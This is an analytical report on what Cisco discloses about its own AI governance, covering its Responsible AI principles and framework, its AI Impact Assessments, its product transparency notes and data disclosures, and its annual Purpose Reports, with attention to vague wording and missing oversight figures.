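# What Cisco discloses about its own AI governance

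## Company-wide principles and the Responsible AI Framework

Cisco Systems is an American technology company based in San Jose, California. It is best known for the routers and switches that carry internet traffic. It also sells security software, the Webex meeting service and, through its Splunk unit, tools for monitoring computer systems. In a statement on modern slavery, Cisco (2025) described its products as technologies that "help to power, secure, and draw insights from the Internet". Cisco (2026) reported record revenue and profit for fiscal year 2026.

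Cisco uses AI from other companies as well as its own, so a policy that covered only the models it trains would miss a good deal. Cisco's chief legal officer, Dev Stahlkopf, wrote in a November 2023 Cisco post on AI and privacy that the company had been putting predictive AI into its products for over a decade, to spot anomalies in networks, predict security threats, supply insights in its meeting software and help its support engineers. Cisco's staff also use AI tools from outside vendors, and the company builds other companies' models into its products. Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that a Cisco security product would use an Anthropic model to probe AI systems for weaknesses.

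Most of what Cisco discloses about its AI governance is in its Trust Center, Trust Portal and Purpose Report. The Trust Center is the section of Cisco's website for general statements, including its AI principles and framework. The home page of Cisco's *Trust Center* also has advice on topics such as keeping children safe online. The Trust Portal is a searchable library where customers can find security, privacy and compliance documents for particular products, including the AI Transparency Technical Notes on individual models. Some of its functions require a Cisco account, according to Cisco's *Trust Portal Guide*, and customers who request confidential documents may not share them, under the terms in Cisco's *Trust Portal FAQ*. The Purpose Report is Cisco's annual report on its social and environmental aims.

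### From the 2018 commitment to the 2024 texts

Cisco made its first public commitment on AI in *Human Rights Position Statements 2018* (Cisco, 2018), which covers six technologies and the rights at stake in each. The short section on AI lists uses where biased data could lead to discrimination: court sentencing, access to credit, the shortlisting of job candidates and the identification of possible terrorists. It also discusses privacy, free expression, children's rights and the loss of jobs to automation. Cisco committed to "human rights by design", which meant assessing new products for human rights risks and reviewing the long-term effects of existing ones.

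In 2018 this was still largely a plan. Cisco's *Human rights must be front and center for artificial intelligence*, the post that announced the statements, listed assessing new products among the company's priorities "moving forward". Cisco's later *Human Rights Due Diligence* makes the stronger claim that the company "incorporated" security, privacy and human rights principles into AI design in 2018.

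Cisco described a forerunner of its present Responsible AI initiative in an earlier Purpose Report, which outlined a "Responsible AI/ML Framework" with its own incident team. Anurag Dhingra, a Cisco senior vice president, announced the present initiative in a 2022 launch post. It had two documents, one with six principles and one with a framework for applying them. Cisco revised both in 2024. The business site Innovation Leader posted the new versions on April 10 in *Cisco Responsible AI Framework & Principles* (2024) and remarked that Cisco "has published more than most companies related to AI".

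The 2024 versions of the framework and principles documents appear to be the latest. In August 2026, Cisco's *How Responsible AI Is Changing the Way Organizations Assess Humanitarian Needs* (2026) still linked to both documents as the company's approach, and in November, Cisco's *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026) again described that approach as based on "six core principles." However, Cisco's *Responsible AI* web page still carried wording close to the 2022 text in September 2026, and its account of where an incident report ends up differs from the one in the framework document.

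### The six principles and their working practices

Cisco's 2024 principles are transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy, security and reliability. For each one, Cisco describes the problem and then gives its "concrete working practices" in italics. A sentence in the description may be only a general remark about AI rather than a statement of what Cisco does.

Under its transparency principle, Cisco aims to tell users "as appropriate" when and how its technologies use AI, what the AI is for, what class of model it is, what data it uses, and which security, privacy and human rights controls apply. Under fairness, Cisco seeks to find and remedy harmful bias in algorithms, training data and applications, but only in those "directly involved in consequential decisions", meaning decisions that could have a legal or human rights impact on someone. It is unclear how much of Cisco's product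 range this covers. Software that ranks job applicants would clearly qualify, but an automatic meeting summary that leaves out one speaker might not, even if a manager later reads it before an appraisal.

Of Cisco's principles, accountability specifies the most procedures. Teams must account for privacy, security and human rights impacts from the start of development to the end of a system's life. The measures include documentation of AI use cases, impact assessments and "appropriate oversight" by leaders from several departments. Cisco also gives customers a channel for feedback and concerns.

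Cisco's privacy and security practices both use the Cisco Secure Development Lifecycle, its standard process for designing and building products. Cisco builds privacy engineering into that process and commits to following its global data protection policy. Its security controls cover resistance to attack, data protection, monitoring, third-party compliance and threat modeling (working out in advance how an attacker might strike). To assess reliability, Cisco reviews whether a system has adequate controls to keep it working as intended in varying conditions. Cisco adds testing and controls if the system could affect safety or is otherwise a potentially higher-risk use.

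### Who does what under the framework

Cisco's 2024 framework is a two-page document in which the company assigns the work, under five headings: guidance and oversight, controls, incident management, industry leadership and external engagement. (Cisco's AI Security Framework, which Cisco presents as a guide for businesses to the risks of AI, is a different document and no evidence of how Cisco governs itself.)

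The Responsible AI Committee advises Cisco and oversees adoption of the framework. Its members are senior executives from engineering, sales, privacy, security, human rights, legal, government affairs, human resources and other functions, so by Cisco's description they are all insiders. The committee also reviews sensitive or high-risk uses of AI that business units propose, and it reviews incident reports for bias or discrimination. Cisco does not say who decides whether a proposed use is high-risk. If the business unit decides, a use it considers harmless may never reach the committee.

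As part of its controls, Cisco requires assessments for "relevant" AI use cases, models and functions. Stahlkopf's 2023 post gives the fullest account of the procedure, now called the AI Impact Assessment. An assessment is triggered when a Cisco engineering team develops a product or feature that runs on AI, or when Cisco engages a vendor to supply AI for internal use. Trained assessors gather information on the model, its training data, any fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), the prompts, the privacy practices and the testing methods. They consider both intended and unintended uses, and try to find and reduce any risk related to the six principles. In a later post on joining the EU AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges ahead of the EU's AI law, Cisco added third-party technologies and vendors to the list.

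Cisco modeled its AI assessment on its privacy impact assessments. According to Cisco's 2023 post, a product can't be approved for launch without a privacy assessment, and Cisco publishes a data sheet on the product afterward. Stahlkopf did not say that either rule applies to the AI assessment. Cisco's *FY25 Purpose Report* (2025) states that an assessment comes before the company "provides, integrates, or deploys AI", but this is weaker than barring unassessed products from launch. It also leaves open what happens after a bad result.

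The date of the procedure is also slightly unclear. In the EU AI Pact post, Stahlkopf said it was created in 2023, as generative AI spread, but in a December 2022 interview with Cisco's newsroom, Stahlkopf had already described design controls that "trigger Responsible AI Impact Assessments". Cisco probably had an earlier, narrower review that it then rebuilt.

Reports of AI incidents go first into the system Cisco already uses for security, data breach and privacy incidents, then to the AI Governance Team, which analyzes them and brings in whichever team can fix the problem. Cisco then shares the findings and the remedy with the person who reported the incident "or a broader group" of customers, employees and partners. The framework sets no deadline for any of these steps and does not require publication.

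The last two headings mostly concern Cisco's dealings with others. Industry leadership covers taking part in forums and standards bodies. External engagement covers working with governments, regulators, research institutions and civil society groups. It also includes a commitment to "monitor, track, and influence" AI legislation, which is more lobbying than self-governance.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

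Cisco's transparency principle is the one that most clearly weakened between 2022 and 2024. In 2022, Cisco wrote that "we inform customers when AI is being used" for decisions that materially affect them, a claim that one uninformed customer would refute. In 2024, it wrote that transparent practices, "such as informing users" of such decisions, build trust. Cisco could fail to inform users without contradicting that statement.

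Two details complicate the verdict. The firm 2022 sentence was in the description of the principle, while the working practice under it was already only a "goal" to inform users with "clarity and consistency". And Cisco's customers are mostly organizations, whereas users include employees and meeting guests affected by the software, so the change from "customers" to "users" could widen the audience. Still, the working practice also became looser, since "as appropriate" replaced clarity and consistency, and Cisco decides what is appropriate. Cisco also dropped the 2022 invitation to tell it "when they disagree with decisions", though a general channel for concerns remains.

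Cisco loosened some other parts of the principles and tightened others. It dropped the sentence "we scrutinize each of our AI offerings", a claim of complete coverage. The 2022 security text included tests against "adversarial machine-learning attacks", meaning inputs or data that an attacker designs to make a model go wrong, but the 2024 text mentions only "cyber-attacks". The reliability principle became firmer. In 2022 only a potential effect on safety led to extra controls, whereas in 2024 any potentially higher-risk use leads to extra controls, validation and testing.

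The framework shows a similar mixture.

| Passage | Cisco's 2022 framework | Cisco's 2024 framework | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model creation, training data, and use in products, services and operations | Development, deployment or use of AI, with explicit mention of third-party models and internal tools | Broader |
| Committee | Executives from business units, sales, privacy and other functions | The same list, with engineering in place of business units | Slight |
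| Assessments | Models and data directly involved in decisions with possible adverse legal or human rights impact | Required for "relevant" uses, models and functions, at or above the standards of local markets | Firmer and broader, but "relevant" has no definition |
| Bias controls | Bias mitigation, model monitoring, fairness and transparency as areas of focus | No equivalent line | Vaguer |
| Incidents covered | Bias and discrimination | Any reported AI incident | Broader |
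| Incident team | Responsible AI Incident Response Team | AI Governance Team | New name, perhaps a new team |
| Reporting line | To a "governance board", then to the submitter or a wider group | To the submitter or a wider group | Looser |
| Industry forums | Three forums by name | "Leading industry forums" | Vaguer |
| Lawmaking | Monitors, tracks and influences | The same, "when and as appropriate" | Slightly looser |
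| Research | Partners with and sponsors research institutions | Adds industry associations and civil society, drops sponsorship | Mixed |

The change to assessments is probably the most important in practice. The 2022 text suited software that scores or sorts people and could easily have excluded a chatbot or a meeting summarizer, while the 2024 text can cover both. The loss of the reporting line matters less for incidents of bias or discrimination, because the committee still reviews those reports. The 2024 framework states no route to senior executives for other incidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

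Cisco widened what the policy covers and removed many of the details that an outsider could check. It gave no reasons in the documents. One innocent explanation is that a policy covering every kind of AI has to be more general than one about biased decisions. Company lawyers also tend to prefer "as appropriate" to an unconditional promise.

### What the documents leave out

Cisco does not name the chair or any member of the Responsible AI Committee in either 2024 document. It also sets no threshold for "sensitive" or "high-risk" and gives no examples of either, although in 2018 it promised to identify higher-risk uses for its engineers and printed several examples. The 2024 documents do not include the number of assessments completed, proposals refused or changed, or incidents received. They also give no schedule for the committee's meetings and do not state that it can stop a product.

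Cisco also does not ban any use of AI outright, either in the AI section of its 2018 statements or in the principles and framework that followed. It has written flat prohibitions on other subjects, even though companies often defend the absence of bans by saying that a general policy cannot foresee every case. In the encryption section of the 2018 statements, Cisco wrote that "we do not deliberately build backdoors into our products", and in the surveillance section it ruled out selling surveillance capabilities to customers in countries where it knows those capabilities are illegal.

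### NIST alignment and outside certificates

Stahlkopf claimed in the 2023 post that the framework "aligns to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to finding, measuring and managing AI risks. Cisco repeated the claim in *Urgency to deploy AI cannot be at the expense of effective governance*, an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and in *What is responsible AI?*, a Cisco web explainer online in August 2026.

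None of the three includes a table matching Cisco's controls to NIST's, and NIST does not appear in either edition of the framework document. NIST does not certify companies against its guide, so "aligns" is Cisco's own judgment. The claim is plausible at the level of headings, since both cover oversight, risk assessment and incident handling, but an outsider cannot test it further. The same goes for the voluntary commitments Cisco cites beside it, such as the EU AI Pact and the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which its chief executive signed.

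An outside audit against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, would be stronger evidence. Cisco's security rival CrowdStrike gained a certificate after an external audit, according to IT Brief UK's *CrowdStrike secures ISO 42001 AI governance standard* (2026), and the business software company ServiceNow has a certificate with a limited scope.

Cisco's public lists contain no such certificate. Cisco's *Security, Privacy, and Trust* lists several outside approvals for privacy but none for AI management. The standard is also missing from Splunk's February 2025 list and from the certificates in Slido's *Cisco's Trust Portal*, a post about Cisco's audience-polling tool. Cisco could have a certificate among the documents it shares only on request, though companies usually advertise them. Cisco does undergo outside audits in related fields. Schellman's *Cisco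 2026 Global CBPR Certification* (2026) certifies that the company meets an international set of rules for moving personal data across borders.

Readers have only Cisco's word on its AI policy. Publishing the policy is still useful because customers, journalists and regulators can hold the company to it. A customer can ask whether a given Webex feature went through an AI Impact Assessment, or what extra testing a higher-risk product received, and Cisco would find it awkward to say there was none. But the policy is not evidence that an assessment took place or that the committee has ever rejected a proposal.

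## Product and model documents on the Trust Portal

The Trust Portal has two kinds of document with more detail than Cisco's principles and framework, which contain little about individual features. An AI Transparency Technical Note describes an AI model and the features that run on it. An Offer Disclosure describes how one product handles data.

### AI Transparency Technical Notes

In its 2024 FAQ, *AI Transparency Technical Notes*, Cisco promises a technical note for "every model used across our generally available Collaboration solutions", including optional add-ons. "Collaboration" is Cisco's name for Webex and related products, such as its contact center software. Cisco organizes the notes by model because one model often serves several features, sometimes in more than one product. Each note summarizes the principles and framework, lists the features that use the model and describes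 the model itself. According to the FAQ, the notes also include examples of training data and of typical inputs and outputs. For a model from another company, Cisco links to that company's papers.

Cisco's *Text Summarization AI Transparency Technical Note* (2024), about four pages long, covers a feature of Webex Connect, a platform for automating a business's conversations with its customers. The feature summarizes those conversations so that contact center staff do not have to read whole transcripts. It runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that Cisco uses through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Cisco chose the model after comparing cost, speed and quality, but the note includes no scores.

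Cisco does not filter personal or health information out of the text before it goes to the model, so it advises customers to mask or remove such data themselves. It has turned on Microsoft's content filter and turned off Microsoft's abuse monitoring, which would have required logging data for human review. Turning off the monitoring is good for privacy but removes one way of catching misuse. However, Cisco's own authorized reviewers "may sample the inputs to and outputs from these models periodically".

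Cisco mostly refers readers to other companies' documents for information on how the model was developed. It links to OpenAI's model card for GPT-3, an earlier model, for training data, and to Microsoft's transparency note for fairness. The FAQ leads customers to expect examples of training data, but they are missing.

Some of the text seems to come from a template. In this note about summarizing conversations, Cisco warns that the output could be harmful if "the description of the code requested by developers" contains harmful content. Cisco also mentions Microsoft's work on mathematical reasoning. Both passages also appear in Cisco's *Training Data Augmentation AI Transparency Technical Note* (2024), which covers a tool that writes sample phrases for training a customer service bot.

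That tool also runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Cisco wrote two notes for one model, although the FAQ says the notes are organized by model. *Understanding AI Agents and Services in Webex Contact Center* lists six more notes, all named after features or products, such as Agent Burnout Detection and Topic Analysis. A customer is probably better off searching by feature. Cisco also sometimes covers more than it promises, since both Webex Connect notes describe beta features.

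### One question, three documents

A company that wants to know what happens to its data when Webex's AI Assistant summarizes a meeting would probably start with Cisco's *AI Development, Data Privacy, Security, and Safety*, a short page in the Webex help center. The page states that every AI feature goes through an AI Impact Assessment, that Microsoft provides the model, and that Cisco does not keep the customer's input once the model has processed it. It does not specify which model Cisco uses or how long the finished summary is kept.

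The company would need a note to identify the model, and according to the FAQ, the help center has a list matching models to features. The Webex Connect note is a fair example for a summary feature. It covers the model and its host, the inputs, the outputs and the active filters. Cisco refers readers to the product's data document for retention periods.

For meetings, that document is Cisco's *Webex Meetings Offer Disclosure* (2026). Cisco keeps AI Assistant content for seven days so that people can download it, but keeps content generated during a meeting only until the meeting ends. Paying customers can keep recordings and their transcripts for up to 360 days, or 1,095 days with an add-on. A company worried about sensitive discussions should therefore check its recording settings before the summaries.

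The company would also find that Amazon Web Services, like Microsoft, handles AI Assistant content, and that Cisco uses it "to provide certain AI features". In slides for a technical session, Cisco (2025) listed approved language models that included Meta's Llama 3.2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Amazon's cloud and several GPT models on Microsoft's. The disclosure does not identify the model behind meeting summaries. Its section on AI is three sentences long and refers readers back to the notes.

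A more drastic option is for the company to turn on end-to-end encryption, which prevents Webex's cloud from decrypting the meeting. This rules out speech recognition and saved transcripts, and presumably any summary that depends on them. It also rules out cloud recording and joining by telephone.

### Training, storage and vendors' assurances

By default, Webex does not train models on customer content. Cisco uses off-the-shelf datasets, internal data or synthetic data instead. In the Webex Meetings disclosure, Cisco states this promise more precisely, saying it does not train Webex Meetings AI models on customer content "without your authorization". The disclosure defines training broadly, to include evaluating, improving, fine-tuning and developing a model.

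Three passages in the addenda to the same disclosure fit awkwardly with that promise:

- If a customer uses the add-on for real-time translation, Cisco may use the audio and transcripts for "product improvement". It keeps them for two years unless the customer opts out.
- Cisco may use the text of voice commands to Webex devices to "train and/or improve Cisco language services". It keeps the text for a year and may store de-identified copies indefinitely.
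- Cisco gives "algorithm improvement" as one reason for its access to face images and the numerical face profiles it derives from them.

All three features are optional, and the last two are off by default. Cisco may regard switching a feature on as authorization, but does not say so in the disclosure. Most customers would probably expect "authorization" to mean that Cisco asks first, but for the translation data, the customer has to object.

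Cisco's statements about other companies are harder to assess, because Cisco can check its own settings more easily than what happens on a vendor's servers. On the help page, Cisco writes that Microsoft "represents" that it will not use customer content to improve its Azure OpenAI models, which attributes the claim to Microsoft. On the same page, Cisco states without attribution that Microsoft does not access, monitor or store customer data, though this probably rests on Microsoft's word as well. Cisco's *Webex AI Agent Security FAQ*, which covers a product for automated customer service, contains similar statements about two speech companies, ElevenLabs and Deepgram.

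| Statement | Where it appears | Whose word it is |
|---|---|---|
| Webex does not train on customer content by default | Cisco's FAQ on the notes | Cisco's, about itself |
| Cisco does not keep input after the model has processed it | Cisco's help page | Cisco's, about itself |
| AI Assistant content lasts seven days | Cisco's Webex Meetings disclosure | Cisco's, about itself |
| Microsoft's abuse monitoring is off | Cisco's text summarization note | Cisco's, about its own settings |
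| Outside model vendors do not store prompts or outputs | Cisco's FAQ on the notes | Cisco's, about its vendors |
| Microsoft does not access, monitor or store customer data | Cisco's help page | Cisco's, about Microsoft |
| Microsoft will not use customer content to improve its models | Cisco's help page | Microsoft's, which Cisco repeats |
| Speech vendors may not train on customer data or keep it | Cisco's AI Agent FAQ | Cisco's, about its vendors |

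The help page and the text summarization note also seem to conflict. If Cisco keeps no input after processing, it is unclear what its reviewers sample. The note covers a different product and dates from 2024, so the two statements could both be true, but customers have good reason to ask Cisco.

### The September 2025 change

On September 10, 2025, Cisco replaced its Privacy Data Sheets with Offer Disclosures. It also merged its Data Briefs, which covered personal data, customer content and systems information, into one document called the General Disclosures. In the announcement, Cisco (2025) cited growing demands from customers and regulators for transparency about data.

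Two EU laws shaped the new documents. Cisco's *Data power the EU Data Act* explains that the Data Act gives customers rights to the data their connected products generate and aims to make it easier to change cloud providers. The act's main rules began to apply two days after Cisco's change. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how banks and other financial firms manage technology risk, including risk from their suppliers. Cisco had published some DORA disclosures separately and moved them into the Offer Disclosures. Cisco's *DORA Regulatory Terms* (2024) also pass duties on to its own suppliers when their services reach a regulated financial firm as part of a Cisco product.

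Cisco reported in its fiscal 2025 Purpose Report that it drew up the Offer Disclosures from questionnaires to its product developers. The disclosures also have a role in Cisco's contracts. Cisco (2025) updated its General Terms on the same day to match the new documents, and its *Data Access Supplemental Terms* rely on them to describe how customers can access their data. By contrast, Cisco calls the AI notes "informational white papers". A false statement in an Offer Disclosure would therefore probably expose Cisco to more legal risk than one in a note.

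For Webex Meetings, the change brought a clearer commitment on AI training. Cisco's *Webex Meetings Privacy Data Sheet* (April 2025) lists things the product does not do, such as selling personal data. The February 2026 disclosure adds training AI on customer content without authorization to its matching list. The seven-day limit for AI Assistant content stayed the same.

The new disclosure also limits what customers may do with the data they obtain. If customers can work out Cisco's algorithms or inferences from that data, Cisco treats the information as a trade secret under its confidentiality terms. This could discourage customers from publishing their own studies of how a Webex algorithm behaves.

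Cisco left the AI notes as they were. It does not mention them in the September announcement, and in 2026 its *Webex AI* help page still listed them, grouped under the Webex Suite, customer experience and devices. The two Webex Connect notes refer readers to Privacy Data Sheets, which Cisco has since replaced. Cisco commits to reviewing the Webex Meetings disclosure every year, but it updates the AI notes only "as and when a change is warranted".

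Cisco does not mention the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in the September announcement, the Webex Meetings disclosure, the FAQ or the two Webex Connect notes. The notes predate the Act's entry into force in August 2024, which could explain the omission, but the disclosure dates from 2026. A customer could still use some of the information in these documents, such as the name of a model, in its own compliance work.

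### How far the documentation goes

Cisco does not give customers the algorithms and data behind its Webex models. It describes its development and design choices as "proprietary and not available to customers". Cisco says it checks each feature for fairness and bias through an AI Impact Assessment, which covers the model's behavior and the fairness of its outputs, but it gives no results and does not describe the tests. Its answer on the quality of training data is much the same. Cisco does not say whether it offers service-level agreements (contractual guarantees of performance) for AI features. Its answer to that question discusses its commitment to reliability instead.

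Cisco can't publish training methods that OpenAI has not shared. But it did its own benchmarking before choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it could publish how often the summaries left out or invented something. Error rates would matter even more for a feature like burnout detection, where a wrong result could affect an individual employee.

The documentation is less systematic for products outside Cisco's collaboration business. Cisco presents the notes on its Responsible AI web page as a project of that business, and it does not appear to have made a similar promise for security, networking or Splunk products. Offer Disclosures do extend beyond collaboration. Cisco's *AI Defense Offer Description*, which covers its product for protecting AI applications, refers customers to that product's disclosure documents for information on data handling.

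In a separate FAQ for its firewalls' AI Assistant, Cisco names the databases that hold customer data but not the model that answers the questions. It says that it does not use customer data to train AI, and also that "customer logs and interactions help refine" the assistant. These statements are compatible if refining means, for example, rewriting the assistant's instructions. But under the broad definition in the Webex Meetings disclosure, using customer data to improve a model counts as training. Cisco evidently has no single public definition of training across its products.

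### The technical reports on Foundation-Sec-8B

Cisco has published much more about the performance of a model it developed itself. Foundation-Sec-8B is a language model for cybersecurity with open weights, so anyone can download and test it. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), Cisco's Foundation AI team and its co-authors, some of them at Yale, describe how they built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on selected cybersecurity text. The resulting model matched the much larger Llama 3.1-70B on certain security tasks. Security Boulevard's *Cisco Unveils Open Source AI Reasoning Model for Cybersecurity Use Cases* (2025) reports that the training data was cut from more than 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 5 billion.

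Cisco followed this with reports on two later versions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that can follow instructions and hold a conversation. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at matching known software vulnerabilities to the type of flaw behind them. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that a third version, which reasons before it answers, scored 75.3% on the same test, compared with 68.4% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model about nine times its size. On multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, the two were almost level, at 69.1% and 69.2%. The reasoning version beat the instruction-following version on eight of ten security benchmarks.

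The two Webex Connect notes contain no figures of this kind. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers write technical reports for other researchers and have an incentive to publish good scores, while the notes help customers decide whether to use a feature. The reports also can't replace product documentation. Cisco uses its Foundation AI model to write weekly security digests in Identity Intelligence, a service with 2,000 customers, according to Techzine's *Cisco Foundation AI takes on key role within Identity Intelligence*. Those customers can't tell from a benchmark score how often a digest misses a suspicious login.

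## AI in the annual Purpose Reports

Cisco publishes a new Purpose Report every year, so readers can see what it adds to or drops from its account of AI governance. The latest appears to be the report for fiscal 2025, which ended on July 26, 2025. In September 2026, Cisco still presented that report as current on its Purpose Reporting Hub, the website that holds the policies and data behind the reports. The fiscal 2026 report may come out soon, since Cisco (2022) released its fiscal 2022 report on December 13, 2022.

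### The reports before fiscal 2025

Cisco described its AI governance in annual reports before it had a public framework. In an extract from its fiscal 2020 report, Cisco outlined an "AI/ML Trust Strategy" (ML is machine learning). The strategy had an executive sponsor, and Cisco planned pilots to test new requirements for AI products. By Cisco's *Purpose Report 2021* (2021), the strategy had become a "Responsible AI/ML Framework".

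The 2021 text has an unusually firm rule that all products and services with AI "must be built according to Cisco's AI/ML design requirements", which Cisco had written together with the engineers who would have to follow them. The report did not include the requirements, so outsiders could not tell how demanding they were. The committee, which was still only planned, would review "sensitive, high-risk, and edge use cases that cannot be effectively mitigated". This suggests that Cisco meant it for problems the engineers could not solve themselves. The 2024 framework does not include the condition about mitigation.

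In its fiscal 2022 report, Cisco (2022) announced that it had set up the committee and was "now conducting assessments". This suggests that Cisco had some form of AI assessment before the 2023 procedure that Stahlkopf described.

The same report has the most concrete example in the series of a fault in Cisco's own AI. Early research versions of Webex's virtual backgrounds worked badly with some hair textures, hairstyles and lighting, and sometimes removed part of the user along with the room. Cisco's engineers decided they needed training data that better represented Webex users, and they fixed the problem before releasing the feature. However, the example is weak evidence that the framework works, because Cisco says it built the framework on the lessons of that case. Cisco also gives no error rates from before or after the fix.

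According to its *FY24 Purpose Report* (2024), Cisco completed "more than 275 AI Impact Assessments" in fiscal 2024, or a little over five a week. The figure is in the section on human rights, five pages after the page on responsible AI. It is probably the best public evidence that the company uses the procedure routinely, although it is Cisco's own count.

The figure is hard to interpret because Cisco does not explain whether one assessment covers a model, a feature or a whole product. It also does not say how many AI uses needed an assessment that year, so readers can't work out what share received one. The count probably leaves out Splunk, because Cisco had recently bought the company and excluded its data from that year's report.

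### The responsible AI page in fiscal 2025

Cisco gives responsible AI one page in the fiscal 2025 report. About seven of the page's roughly two dozen sentences concern how the company governs its own AI, and most of those are general statements about responsibility and the six principles. Only two describe a procedure. Cisco says that an AI Impact Assessment comes before the company supplies or uses AI, and that the assessment covers "the underlying models and their technical underpinnings".

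Much of the rest describes Cisco's work with other organizations. Cisco is a founding member of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, and leads a consortium that studies which skills workers will need as AI spreads. It also helped the US government's cybersecurity agency write a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. These activities may well be useful, but they don't necessarily change how Cisco reviews its own products.

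Two of the government projects on the page have even less to do with how Cisco governs its own AI. In Saudi Arabia, Cisco plans to help the AI company HUMAIN build the country's AI infrastructure "from the ground up". In Indonesia, it is supporting an AI center with partners that include the chipmaker Nvidia, and aims to train 500,000 people in digital and cybersecurity skills by the end of fiscal 2030. It had trained 145,000 by the end of fiscal 2025.

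Cisco presents the Saudi project as part of "Advancing Responsible AI" but does not mention a human rights review in that passage. On the hub, Cisco lists entering a market and exporting regulated products among the events that could lead it to investigate human rights risks, and it also considers the risks of customers in sensitive sectors. Cisco may have done such a review for HUMAIN without mentioning it. It is also unclear whether the AI Impact Assessment would apply, since Cisco could supply the network for a data center without supplying any of the AI that runs there.

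The page also has a box on AI Defense, a Cisco security product that the company calls "a powerful example of responsible AI in action". It could be one if Cisco used it to protect its own AI, but the box only describes what the product does. The report also uses the box's heading, "All In on AI", for items on an AI assistant for human resources and on AI policy.

### What Cisco counts

Cisco publishes many figures on how much its employees use AI. In fiscal 2025, more than 37,000 employees, about 43% of the workforce, completed AI courses, up 76% from the year before. Two-thirds of employees used CIRCUIT, an internal assistant that gives them access to several AI models. They had 17 million interactions with it, or roughly 300 per user.

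Use has since grown a great deal. The National CIO Review's *Cisco Sees Private AI Driving a New Infrastructure Cycle* reports that CIRCUIT processed more than 75 million prompts in the last quarter of fiscal 2026 alone. AI also resolved 145,000 support cases that year without human involvement. A prompt and an "interaction" may not be the same, but a change of definition is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

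Cisco discloses far fewer figures on oversight. In the table below, "none" means that it gives no figure on the AI or human rights pages of that year's report.

| Activity | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who completed AI courses | About 21,000, judging by the growth rate | More than 37,000 |
| Employees who used CIRCUIT | Not yet launched | 66% |
| AI Impact Assessments completed | More than 275 | None |
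| AI uses changed or refused after assessment | None | None |
| AI incidents | None | None |
| Questions and reports to Cisco's Ethics Office | 1,784 | 1,748 |

The number of assessments is the one relevant figure that Cisco had already published, but Cisco did not update it for fiscal 2025 and gives no reason for omitting it. A lower number would not necessarily have been bad news. For example, Cisco might have assessed a model once and relied on the result for several features.

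Training could count as governance if it taught employees when not to use AI. Cisco created a separate course on data privacy, inclusive design and keeping humans involved in decisions, but it does not report how many people took it. In a letter accompanying *Cisco's FY25 Purpose Report*, Katsoudas (2026) presented the 37,000 figure mainly as a sign of the company's ability to innovate. Cisco's research found that 91% of focus group participants were learning AI by trial and error as well as through its courses.

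Confidentiality can't fully explain the missing numbers, because Cisco publishes similar numbers on other sensitive matters. Twice a year, it reports how many government requests for data it receives and how many it rejects. It also breaks down the cases that reach its Ethics Office, 43% of which were allegations of misconduct in fiscal 2025. A total for AI proposals that Cisco changed or refused would reveal no more about any one product than these figures do about any one customer or employee.

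Cisco also has no AI governance target among the company-wide goals in its fiscal 2025 report, which cover subjects such as emissions, packaging and training. A target can force a company to report bad news. Cisco aimed for 50% recycled plastic in its products by fiscal 2025 and had to disclose that it reached only 45%. A goal such as assessing every new AI feature before launch would put the same pressure on Cisco to disclose a shortfall.

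### How much AI the assessments cover

Cisco has described the scope of its AI assessments in three different ways. In the 2024 framework, Cisco requires them for "relevant AI use cases, models, and functions". On the Webex help page, it says every AI feature goes through one. In the fiscal 2025 report, it says it assesses all AI that it provides, integrates or deploys, which would include models from other companies and internal tools such as CIRCUIT.

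The help page and the report are easy to reconcile, since Webex features are part of what Cisco provides. The framework is harder to reconcile with them because of the word "relevant". If that word excludes only things like research prototypes that no customer or employee uses, all three statements can be true. Cisco may also have widened its practice after it wrote the framework. But if employees first screen out uses they consider minor, the report's claim is too broad.

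The more generous reading seems more likely for new AI, because neither of the two triggers Stahlkopf named in 2023 depended on the level of risk. Cisco's fiscal 2024 report also describes a process that covers its products, internal operations and vendors.

It is less clear whether Cisco has assessed its older AI. Some of its predictive AI features were on the market before the assessment existed, and Cisco does not say whether it assessed them later.

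Cisco's use of machine learning to find signs of employee misconduct would be a good test of the fiscal 2025 claim. The company started with sales transactions and expanded the use in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. A false alarm could put an innocent employee under suspicion, so this is the kind of system that most needs a check for bias. If the claim is accurate, Cisco assessed the latest version before deploying it, but it does not mention an assessment in its description of the system.

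A customer should therefore treat the framework as the minimum and ask about the feature it plans to use. Asking Cisco for an example of an AI use that is not "relevant" would also help.

### AI and human rights

Cisco also treats AI assessments as part of its human rights work. In the fiscal 2025 report, it says its AI Governance program and AI Impact Assessments help identify risks, "including those related to human rights". Its staff consider vulnerable users and unintended uses when they review a product's design.

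Cisco explains in its document on human rights due diligence that it has added triggers for a fuller investigation to its AI governance process, so an AI assessment can also lead to one. In such an investigation, human rights staff also consult, "as appropriate", people whom a product could affect, academics and civil society groups. Cisco does not mention such consultation in its descriptions of the AI assessment.

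The human rights team also has a clearer connection to Cisco's senior leadership. It reports to the chief legal officer, and a board committee oversees the human rights risks that management identifies. An AI problem could therefore reach the board if Cisco classified it as a human rights risk.

Cisco's most specific human rights project on AI concerns data enrichment workers, who label, correct and refine the data that AI developers use. In fiscal 2024, which ended in July 2024, Cisco conducted a human rights impact assessment on these workers, a study of how an activity affects people's rights and who is at risk. In the fiscal 2024 report, Cisco listed low wages, job insecurity, excessive hours, and mental and physical stress as possible risks for them.

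The subject is a good choice because someone reviewing a finished AI feature could easily overlook the people who prepared its data. It is also difficult for Cisco, because much of the data labeling for the outside models it uses probably took place in other companies' supply chains, where Cisco has less influence.

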